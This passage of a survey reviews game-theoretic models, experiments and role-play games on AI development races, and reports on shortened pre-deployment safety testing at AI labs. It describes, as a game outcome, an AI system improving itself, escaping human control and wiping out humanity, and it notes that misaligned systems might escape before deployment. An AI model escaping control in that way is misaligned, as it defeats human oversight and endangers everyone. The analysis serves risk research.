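The models described so far assume that developers work out their best choice. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, instead use evolutionary game theory to study which habits spread when developers tend to copy whoever is doing better.

The model is a race of W rounds. Developers earn a small benefit b for each round they lead and a large prize B for finishing first. Safe developers pay a cost c in every round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid this cost and move at a higher speed s, so they finish in W/s rounds. With probability p, an unsafe developer suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained. Others may also detect its conduct in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round. A third type of developer starts safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

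When AI supremacy is close, the final prize outweighs everything else, and two thresholds determine the outcome. Two safe developers finish together and split the prize. Two unsafe ones also split it, but they get there s times as fast, and each keeps its winnings with probability 1 − p. Measured by winnings per round, both do better by being safe if 1 is greater than s(1 − p), that is, if

p > 1 − 1/s

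What spreads also depends on what happens when the two types meet. An unsafe developer beats a safe one and takes the whole prize. Against one opponent of each type, a safe developer wins half a prize in total, and an unsafe one wins one and a half prizes at s times the pace. Safe conduct therefore spreads only if 1 is greater than 3s(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger is great enough to make developers careful without rules. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe conduct becomes dominant, even though developers would all do better if they were all safe. Below 33%, unsafe conduct is also dominant, but it gives developers the highest average payoff. Han and colleagues call this region the "innovation zone" and warn that safety rules could do harm there.

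Even a small gain in speed can be enough to make unsafe conduct spread. Suppose a company spends 26 weeks building a system and two weeks testing it. Skipping the tests makes the company about 1.08 times as fast, and in the model unsafe conduct spreads unless the chance of a setback exceeds 69%. The threshold is so high because the model assumes that any advantage in speed wins the whole prize. If customers or luck also helped decide the winner, saving two weeks would matter much less.

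The length of the race matters too. In simulations with a 60% chance of a setback, unsafe developers took over when the prize was near, but safe developers and copiers did better when it was far off. In long races, copiers resist unsafe rivals better than always-safe developers do when detection is unlikely, but worse when it is likely. In short races, copying does not change the thresholds.

For misalignment, the innovation zone is misleading. In the basic model, a setback hurts only the unsafe developer. Han and colleagues also consider setbacks that hurt every racer and find the same thresholds, but they still measure social welfare as the racers' average payoff. With s = 1.5, a 30% chance of disaster falls inside the innovation zone. If that disaster killed everyone, billions of people who had no share in the prize would bear most of the loss. The size of the racing penalty is also an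 assumption, since the difference in risk between an unsafe developer and a safe one is p.

### Two countries choosing a pace

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose at the same time, and exactly one of them develops AGI. That country receives a payoff A. The other country receives a payoff B, which is also positive because it can adopt the technology later.

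For example, let A be 10 and B be 4. Suppose that a country that accelerates alone always comes first, that countries moving at the same pace have even chances, and that accelerated AGI lowers both countries' payoffs by 2. If both follow the baseline, each expects 7. If both accelerate, each expects 5. If only one accelerates, it gets 8 and its rival gets 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, but when both accelerate they expect 5 instead of the 7 they could have had.

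If the loss from accelerated AGI rises to 8, a country that accelerates alone gets only 2, so it prefers the baseline as long as its rival stays there too. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it still accelerates, because it then gets −1 instead of −4. Both countries may stay at the baseline or both may accelerate, depending on what each expects the other to do.

These invented payoffs illustrate the main result of Abraham and colleagues. When the advantage of moving first outweighs the perceived risks, countries are more likely to accelerate. When the perceived costs exceed that advantage, cooperation becomes more stable, but countries may still accelerate. Persuading governments that AGI is dangerous would therefore make an agreement easier to keep, but it would not be enough to produce one.

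The RAND model cannot isolate how much racing adds to the risk of a misalignment catastrophe, because it combines loss of control with new weapons, great-power conflict and other threats when it measures the harm from acceleration. The model also depends on what countries believe, so two governments could race because both overestimate the benefits of being first.

### Does safety have to cost speed?

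A company can also do more safety research without taking resources from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving some of the customers' share to safety lowers it to 51% without delaying any new capability. If the risk at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases, the resulting risk is within one percentage point of the risk under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

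That model has only one lab, and a regulator makes the choice. A lab that acted alone would lose customers to its rivals. Even if every lab had to follow the same rule, competition could undo part of the benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three racing labs. When the share of their computing power spent on safety rises from 5% to 25%, they increase the share spent on capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all that remains. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, but it would have fallen further if they had not sped up.

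Competition can also slow developers down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. The advantage of being first can make them deploy too early, which is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait to see how a rival's deployment turns out. Waiting helps only if the rival's failure is small enough to learn from.

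### The models compared

The models differ in who suffers from a disaster and in what developers can do about it. None of the figures in the table comes from measurements of how AI companies behave.

| Model | Who bears the disaster | What players choose | What raises the risk | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | All firms, in or out of the race | Division of resources between speed and safety | Splitting a fixed pool among more firms | Main results are qualitative |
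| Polborn | All developers | How freely the AI may act | A more decisive contest; often, having just two rivals | Theory, with no estimates |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | All labs | Share of computing power for capability research | More labs; a more decisive contest | Forecasters' worked example and assumed values |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | All states | Safety or performance | Usually, a more decisive race | Main results are qualitative |
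| Bova and colleagues | All teams | Safety level | A larger private prize for the winner | Values chosen for illustration |
| Han and colleagues | The unsafe developer, or all racers in an extension | Safe, unsafe or copying conduct | A nearby prize and a large gain in speed | Values chosen for illustration |
| Abraham and colleagues | Both countries | Baseline or accelerated development | A first-mover advantage larger than the perceived risks | Theory, with no estimates |

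## Models in which shared danger restrains rivals

A disaster that would ruin every developer gives each of them a reason to slow down, but in most of the models described so far, that reason is too weak to stop the race. For instance, the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. But developers in those models mostly choose once and cannot respond to their rivals' moves. When rivals can watch each other and adjust, fear of a shared disaster sometimes restrains them without any agreement or rule.

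### A moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking firms would pace themselves voluntarily, as several AI company leaders have said they want to. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any time. A firm's capability is its accumulated progress, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant rate g, which is between 0 and 1 and which the firms cannot affect.

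As long as the frontier is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it there is a hazard rate λ, which can grow with the distance between the two. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. With a constant hazard rate, the probability of getting through t years above the threshold is

survival = e^(−λt)

Suppose the hazard rate is 20% a year and the firms start at the threshold. If both race for five years, the chance of survival is e^(−0.2 × 5), or 37%. If both advance at speed g, the frontier stays on the threshold, so the hazard rate is zero and survival is certain. The racing penalty compared with a coordinated slowdown is 63 percentage points over five years. This penalty is as large as it can be because, as in the 2013 model, the careful alternative is perfectly safe by assumption.

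Slowing down late is less effective, because systems that are already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause. If g is 1/2, the threshold takes another year to catch up with the frontier after a year of racing. The firms are then in danger for two years, and their chance of survival is 67%.

### When firms race and when they pace

A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. Pacing means going slower by 1 − g. If both firms slow down together, each gives up profit growth of only (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress makes up for part of the loss. If the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh show that these two amounts divide the possibilities into three regions:

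- If the hazard rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

When the hazard rate rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate at which racing would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the rising rate.

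For an invented example, let α be 60% a year, β 40% and g 1/2. The cutoffs are then 10% and 30% a year.

| Hazard rate above the threshold | What the firms do | Chance of disaster within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | Race | 22% |
| 20% a year | Race or pace | 63% or 0% |
| 40% a year | Pace | 0% |

In the middle region both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve that by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader slows until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. This loss is small, but it is enough to keep a leader racing if it expects its rival to race regardless.

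Restraint also requires the leader to give up its lead. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the firm behind races to catch up, and once they are level, both move at the speed safety allows. Many American officials would find this hard to accept if the follower were China.

Pacing also has to start early enough. If firms in the example discount the future at 30% a year and the hazard rate is 20%, two firms that are level in the race will pause only if safety can catch up within about 1.6 years. If they have raced for longer than that, both prefer to keep going, and a disaster is certain eventually.

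Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. Raising g from 1/2 to 3/4 lowers the cutoffs from 10% and 30% to 5% and 15%, so a hazard rate of 20% is now enough to rule out racing. Patience also helps when the hazard rises with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

Firms could also use more elaborate strategies, such as punishing a rival for what it did years ago. Fudenberg and Koh derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date, which holds for all such strategies as long as the firms' threats are credible. A firm can guarantee itself a certain expected profit by pausing, because its rival also wants to survive. If the probability of disaster were high enough to push the firm's expected profit below that level, it would pause instead. The proof requires the firms to start tied at the threshold, safety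 to advance at more than half of full speed, and firms to discount the future at a rate above α. The example above does not meet these conditions, and real AI companies may not either.

### What rivals cannot see

Fudenberg and Koh account for unreleased AI models by assuming that each firm sees its rival's capability only after a fixed lag. A firm that has promised to pace can then race in secret and build a lead before anyone responds.

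The firms can tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater. In the example above, pacing survives a lag of up to three months if the hazard rate is 11% a year, six months if it is 12%, and 2.9 years if it is 20%. Above 30%, it survives any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could help by shortening the lag. This version of the model assumes that only deployed systems cause harm, but a misaligned system might escape from the company building it before it is deployed.

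In their earlier paper *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop. The danger comes from building more powerful systems, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither races forever, but they can still race far past the point where they should stop.

In one case the paper plots, the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and climbs as the technology advances. When both firms advance together, their profits grow at a rate of 0.3. A firm that advances alone gains at a rate of 0.8, because it also takes customers from its rival. Firms acting together would stop when the hazard rate reached 0.3, with a 22% chance of a disaster by then. Competing firms continue until it reaches 0.8, and the chance of a disaster by then is 78%. The racing penalty is 56 percentage points, even though the firms have full information,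 fear the same disaster and eventually stop.

Racing until disaster can be an equilibrium if firms learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped. Mistrust has a similar effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rational firms would both like to stop immediately, but each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or never. At high levels, two rational firms rarely race forever. Better monitoring can backfire when trust is intermediate, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait to find out before stopping itself.

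Emery-Xu and colleagues found information about ability risky in nearly winner-take-all races. Fudenberg and Koh mostly consider information about conduct, which lets a firm reward restraint and respond to cheating. An inspection regime that revealed only whether companies were keeping to an agreed pace might therefore be safer than one that also published their exact capabilities.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers the opposite extreme, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. In the model, labs then slow to the pace they would have agreed on, because none can get ahead and each bears all the danger that its own research adds. Real open-source releases are delayed and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals.

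### Why a larger catastrophe might deter nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that rivals deploy early however large the catastrophe would be. The disagreement comes from how the paper defines waiting. Two players can deploy AGI at a cost I. It is safe with probability π, in which case the first to deploy wins a prize V. Otherwise both lose D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

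deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

wait: −(1 − π)D

The loss from catastrophe cancels out, so a player deploys whenever πV is larger than I. Let V be 100, I be 10, π be 0.8 and D be 500. Deploying is worth −30 and waiting is worth −100, so each player tries to deploy first even though its expected payoff is negative. The paper calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from 12.5 to 137.5. A larger D widens the region without changing what players do. A higher probability of disaster can make players hold back, but in this example it would have to exceed 90%.

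The crucial assumption is in the second payoff, which treats a player that waits as certain to see its rival deploy at that same moment, with the same chance of disaster. Under that assumption, waiting makes nobody safer, and the comparison leaves out the possibility that both players wait. Yet in the paper's formula for safety, π rises with research time, and doubling the time it takes to reach 80% would bring it to 96%. If both players waited that long, the winner would get 66 and the loser −20, an average of 23. The size of the catastrophe, D, would then matter a great deal, because a larger D makes waiting together more valuable.

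Such a delay would still be fragile, because a player who expected its rival to deploy on an agreed date could deploy the day before and take the whole prize. The rival could not respond, because the first deployment ends the game. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, capability grows gradually, so a rival can still respond when a firm breaks the pace. Shared danger therefore restrains rivals poorly when a single secret step decides the outcome, and better when cheating takes time and others can see it.

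The paper contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. A country that does not launch a nuclear attack can expect to survive as long as its enemy does not launch one either, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. The paper's results also differ from those of Abraham and colleagues, who found that countries may cooperate if they think AGI is dangerous enough. Abraham and colleagues study how countries decide whether to accelerate, while the paper assumes that a rival will accelerate.

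Players who think themselves safer than their rivals have another reason to deploy first. If a player believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 80% and its rival's with probability 70%, going first is worth 0.1 × D more, or 50 in the example, so a larger catastrophe gives it more reason to hurry. This is a real danger among AI companies, because several say they are in the race partly because others would be less careful, though at most one of them can be the safest.

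The paper's remedies break the symmetry between the payoffs. One is to make a developer post a bond that it forfeits if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. To match the interests of both players, the bond would have to be 2D, which the author concedes nobody could pay if D is the cost of global ruin. Another remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48% of it for the players to wait as long as their joint interest requires.

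*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* supports the idea that competition for the prize causes most of the risk added by racing. If the risk at full speed is 75%, removing the contest closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If it is 25%, removing the contest closes 69%. These shares are smaller if the calculation makes each lab bear the whole danger before removing the contest. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap in the 75% case and 44% in the 25% case. Either way, shared danger would slow the labs considerably if being first were worth less.

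### A pause out of self-interest

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to two countries that can race towards superintelligence or pause. A country gains 1 from a safe win and loses C from an uncontrolled AI, where C may be much more than 1. A country that pauses may still win, unlike the waiting player in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, and its AI is then safe.

The result for two evenly matched countries depends on C. If the winner takes everything and the outcome depends mostly on capability, with little left to luck, their formulas give these ranges:

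- Below about 1.6, each country races whatever the other does.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

C measures the harm as governments see it, and they may put it lower than most people, who would say that human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. A government may doubt that AI could escape control or care mainly about its position in the world, so the model does not necessarily predict that countries will pause. The thresholds also depend on how much winning matters, and they fall to 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser of a safe race still gets 30% of the winner's payoff.

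When one country has a clear lead, it may pause while the other races to catch up. Suppose the lead is about a third larger than the advantage that racing gives over a rival that pauses. The leader then pauses and the laggard races when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The laggard wins 38% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. If one of two evenly matched countries pauses alone, the risk falls only to 12%. In this model, a unilateral slowdown therefore reduces the risk much more when the country that slows has a large lead.

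These percentages all follow from the assumed safety levels, 0.85 for a racing country and 1 for a pausing one. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15-percentage-point penalty for racing compared with a mutual pause. They based it on surveys in which researchers forecast how AI would turn out but did not compare a race with a pause.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, which would make a moratorium more plausible. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the founding of AI safety institutes. This evidence doesn't address how much governments value winning. If they have also come to believe that the winner will dominate the world, the level of danger at which they would accept a pause may have risen as fast as the danger they perceive.

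### Waiting to learn

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model states racing to deploy a risky technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level in each period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait to learn more. At the highest level the technology is perfectly safe, although an extension without that assumption gives largely similar results. Each state wants to win the race but would rather lose it than have a disaster occur.

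Making the most powerful version safer can increase the total risk in this model. In one illustration, one state is ahead, enmity is fairly low at 0.3, and deploying the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. If the risk from deploying the most powerful version is above about 20%, both states hold off at first, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Working through the model with these values gives a total risk of about 4% over the whole race. If the risk from the most powerful version is slightly below 17%, both states deploy it at every stage, and the total risk is about 18%. Both totals assume that the states coordinate on the least dangerous equilibrium.

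In the model, a laggard that catches up can lower or raise the risk. If enmity is high and the laggard's less advanced technology has a decent chance of success, the laggard gambles on it. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who can still win, but only by cutting a corner. Catching up makes the laggard more cautious, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. If enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, the laggard doesn't try until it catches up, so a closer race is more dangerous.

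In the 2013 model, when teams knew each other's capabilities, a narrower gap always made the leader less careful. The newer result makes it harder to say whether export controls on chips reduce the risk from a race with China. Controls that left China far behind might discourage it from racing, but controls that left it slightly behind and more hostile could encourage it to deploy systems it did not understand. Stafford and colleagues are more confident about the effect of enmity. In their model, more enmity never lowers the risk.

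### Moderate danger can be the worst case

Total risk does not always rise with the danger of the technology, because greater danger can deter firms from racing. In the example based on *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the chance of disaster within five years can rise to 78% as the hazard rate approaches 30% a year. Just above 30%, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the chance of disaster is zero if the firms pace.

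Partial progress on safety can therefore increase the risk. If researchers lowered the hazard rate from 40% to 20%, firms that had been pacing might start to race, and the five-year risk could go from zero to 63%. Research that made the safety threshold rise faster would make racing less likely, because firms would give up less by keeping to the threshold. Safety work would also avoid the problem if it made the technology so safe that even racing carried little risk.

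In these models, rivals restrain themselves according to the danger they perceive. Suppose the true hazard rate is 40% a year but company leaders put it at 5%. They race, and the chance of disaster within five years is 86%, when a correct estimate could have led them to proceed at a safe pace. A smaller mistake, such as believing the rate is 25% when it is 35%, also makes racing possible, with a five-year risk of 83% if they race. Overestimating the danger costs firms profit and delays the benefits of AI, but in this model it cannot cause a disaster. Safety tests that miss misalignment therefore let dangerous systems through and also weaken the fear that might have slowed the race.

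A limited disaster might correct the mistake. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that such a "warning shot" would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a warning shot could stop the race if it came early enough. With a hazard rate of 40% and the other values used above, firms that are level in the race are willing to pause for at most about 2.6 years while safety catches up. If they learned the true danger only after three years of racing, they would keep racing.

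## Experiments with race games and simulations

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han found that people in a simple AI race mostly did not become more careful when recklessness was more likely to cost them their winnings.

### A race between two strangers

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online between June 2024 and July 2025, and 340 of them finished the experiment. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on choices and luck. Participants played in pairs, with each player representing a company in a race for "technological supremacy".

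The game adapts the evolutionary model of Han and colleagues. In every round, both companies choose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Each company also gets 1 point for the round if both are safe and 2 points if both are unsafe. If they differ, the unsafe company gets 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine rounds. The company that has advanced furthest by the end wins 100 points, worth £2. If the companies tie, they split the prize.

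A reckless winner may end up with nothing, because it can suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race:

chance of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which it chose unsafe

For example, if the maximum risk is 60%, a winner that chose the unsafe option in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything. If the companies tie, both face this risk. A loser keeps its few points no matter how often it chose the unsafe option.

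Domingos and Han set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. The table shows how many points companies would earn on average if they made the same choice in every round. The last column shows how often participants chose the unsafe option after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Each, if both are safe | Each, if both are unsafe | Unsafe company with a safe rival | Safe company with an unsafe rival | Participants' unsafe choices |
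|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a company does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. At 60% and 90%, each company does best by matching its rival, and two safe companies earn far more than two unsafe ones. Yet participants who faced the 90% maximum chose unsafe more than half the time. A winner who chose unsafe as often as the average participant had about a 51% chance of losing everything. The evolutionary model predicts almost no unsafe choices at that maximum risk, unless players often behave randomly.

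Before collecting data, Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the risk was 90% than when it was 60%. When they found no difference, they added the 10% group. Its members chose unsafe about 8 percentage points more often than the others. This is the only sign that the size of the risk mattered, and it is weak because the three groups played at different times and differed in makeup. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant in an analysis that adjusts for nationality and other characteristics and accounts for participants playing in pairs.

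Participants' general willingness to take risks did not explain their choices either. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70 points. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose unsafe development.

### Matching the rival

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. The odds that a participant would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Participants were also more likely to switch to safe development after the rival made a safe move. People often reciprocate in this way in repeated games. Domingos and Han conclude that policy should try to reduce the pressure to match a rival's unsafe conduct, for example through monitoring and credible commitments to safety. That fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that firms can sustain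 a slower pace if each sees the other's actions.

The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. It is statistically significant in only one version of the full analysis, and only after rounds in which both companies had been safe. After a participant's own unsafe choice, the estimate is that those who were ahead chose unsafe development slightly more often. Domingos and Han found both patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed. They present them as associations because a player's position and the rival's last move both depend on what happened earlier in the race.

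Every participant in the experiment also had a rival, so nobody knows how many of the unsafe choices were due to racing. If the game's payoff formula is extended to a company with no rival, that company would earn the most by always being safe, even at the 10% maximum, because it would win the prize anyway. But people who played no more safely at 90% than at 60% might have gambled without a rival too. Adding a group of solo players would have made it possible to estimate the racing penalty, at least for behaviour in this game.

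### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared seven AI language models with 340 of the human participants over the first five rounds of the same two-company race. The people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22% and 33% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The other two Gemini models chose it at least 73% of the time.

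Some of the models responded to risk more strongly than people did. Gemini-3-Flash chose the unsafe option every time when the maximum risk was 10%, 72% of the time at 60%, and 54% of the time at 90%. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose it at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The two OpenAI models did not respond consistently to risk.

GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about as often as people did, but its choices had little to do with the rival's previous move, which was the best predictor of people's choices. Instructions could affect the models' choices more than anything in the race. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive to some models as cautious and to others as fond of risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

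It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a detailed test, one older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race after a move and 17% of those that required working out expected payoffs. The share of this model's choices that were unsafe also ranged from zero to about a third depending on the story the researchers used to present the game, even though the rules stayed the same.

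Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five copies of the same model. If more competitors made developers more reckless, unsafe choices should rise with each added company, but they did not rise steadily:

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

These results do not settle the theoretical dispute over whether more rivals make a race more dangerous. There were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies, and adding a company also changed the points awarded in each round. The results also come from AI models, so they are poor evidence of how the people who run AI companies would act. They would matter more if those companies began letting their models make safety decisions.

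### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing exercises are less controlled than these experiments, but they let players negotiate, make threats and set policy. Shahar Avin, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), conceived one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, after taking part in 2017 in a three-person role-play about the future of AI. That earlier game "did not end well", according to CSER's page on Intelligence Rising.

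Players form teams that represent governments and technology companies. Each turn, they decide how to spend limited resources, including how much to put into safety research, and they can take political steps such as restricting exports. A "technology tree" lays out the advances that research can unlock, and a moderator tells the teams the results of their decisions.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) describes a game played in Paris by 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator had announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan was now more likely. Research breakthroughs then brought human-level AI within reach by 2027. No team spent anything on safety research that turn, and the moderator warned that on this path an AI catastrophe was only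 a matter of time. The teams distrusted each other and kept racing until one deployed a powerful system without being sure it was safe. The system improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played over four years, drawing on the experience of three senior facilitators. In the games, players try to gather the researchers, computing power and data needed for AI progress. Disruptions to the chip supply slow AI without stopping it and make the world less stable, as in Paris. American technology companies often clash with their government over autonomous weapons, but then strike deals with it over policy or resources. Running the games made the facilitators considerably more worried about the consequences of a race, particularly a war started by fear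 of AI, which would not count towards the racing penalty.

Facilitators strongly influence how these games end. In Paris, the players chose to spend nothing on safety that turn, but the moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, decided what happened next. Gruetzemacher, the review's lead author, hoped players would leave with a more visceral sense of how fast things can go wrong. According to TIME, the rules are based on the assumption that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. The exercise is also meant to teach players lessons from research on AI governance. A game that ends in extinction illustrates that research but is not independent evidence for it.

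The players' own decisions are better evidence. People who knew about government and AI neglected safety while a moderator was warning them about it. Still, losing a game has no real consequences, and some players may have wanted to see what would happen. The review relies on the facilitators' recollections, and the games had no comparison group in which one team developed AI without rivals.

The US government has run similar exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he started a planning process in 2022 in which officials tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves in an AI race and played them against each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended.

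### From unsafe choices to a probability

In Domingos and Han's game, recklessness endangers only the reckless company, and only if it wins or ties, but a misalignment catastrophe would harm everyone. People might take more risks when others share the harm than when they bear it alone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, for example, labs race partly because each bears only some of the danger that its speed adds. A cautious player in the experiment could also rule out a setback by staying behind, whereas a cautious AI company could still be destroyed in a disaster that its rival caused.

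Shared danger could also make people more careful than they were in the experiment. Someone willing to gamble with £2 of their own might refuse to gamble with other people's lives. Each company would have a stake in its rival's safety, and so a reason to seek an agreement, but the participants were anonymous and had no way to negotiate. An experiment in which one company's setback wiped out both companies' earnings would show which effect is stronger.

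The results are harder to apply to real companies because the stakes were small and the participants, who were 28 years old on average, had only two minutes for each decision. The leaders of an AI company can consult experts and take months to decide. They would lose their lives in a catastrophe, but they are also tempted by a vastly larger prize. Still, the experiment shows that people will often accept a large risk to themselves when being unsafe helps them win, and that they tend to follow a rival who cuts safety. This is a reason to doubt models in which danger alone makes rivals careful.

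None of these studies can give a probability of catastrophe, because their designers decided how dangerous an unsafe choice would be. In Domingos and Han's study, a winner who chooses unsafe 56% of the time would have about a 6% chance of a setback if they set the maximum risk at 10%, and about a 50% chance if they set it at 90%. For real AI, the corresponding number is how much cutting, say, a month of testing raises the chance of losing control, which depends on how hard alignment is and which precautions developers skip.

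## Testing time at AI companies

The best-known evidence that competition has shortened safety testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report about OpenAI. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), its reporters spoke to eight people familiar with the matter and learned that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models. OpenAI had also put fewer resources into the tests. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

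Both accounts link the shorter tests to OpenAI's efforts to stay ahead of rivals, and City AM names Google, Meta and xAI. When a reporter asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its written policy on severe risks.

### What outside testers got

Outside testers' time with a model is easier to document than the company's own testing time. The blogger miclchen listed outside testing periods in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using testers' reports and system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models. Miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and only spot-checked the results, so some entries may contain errors.

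The testers include METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, are government bodies, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. The six-month figure for GPT-4 comes from City AM, and the rest of the table comes from miclchen.

| Model and release | Outside testing | Documented in | Circumstances |
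|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months | Press report | OpenAI began recruiting experts about seven months before release |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About 2.5 months before release | System card | Testing continued until late June, after release |
| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | 12 and 6 days (METR) | METR report | Tests ended three days before release |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | About a week (METR) | METR report | METR did most of its work in a single week |
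| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days (METR) | System card | METR had an earlier version of the model |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 15 days or three weeks (METR) | System card; METR report | The two documents differ |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Three weeks (METR) | METR report | Access began four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Under a week (AISI and Apollo) | System card; later paper | Anthropic called it "fairly short notice" |
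| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks (METR) | METR report | Preliminary findings came after ten days |
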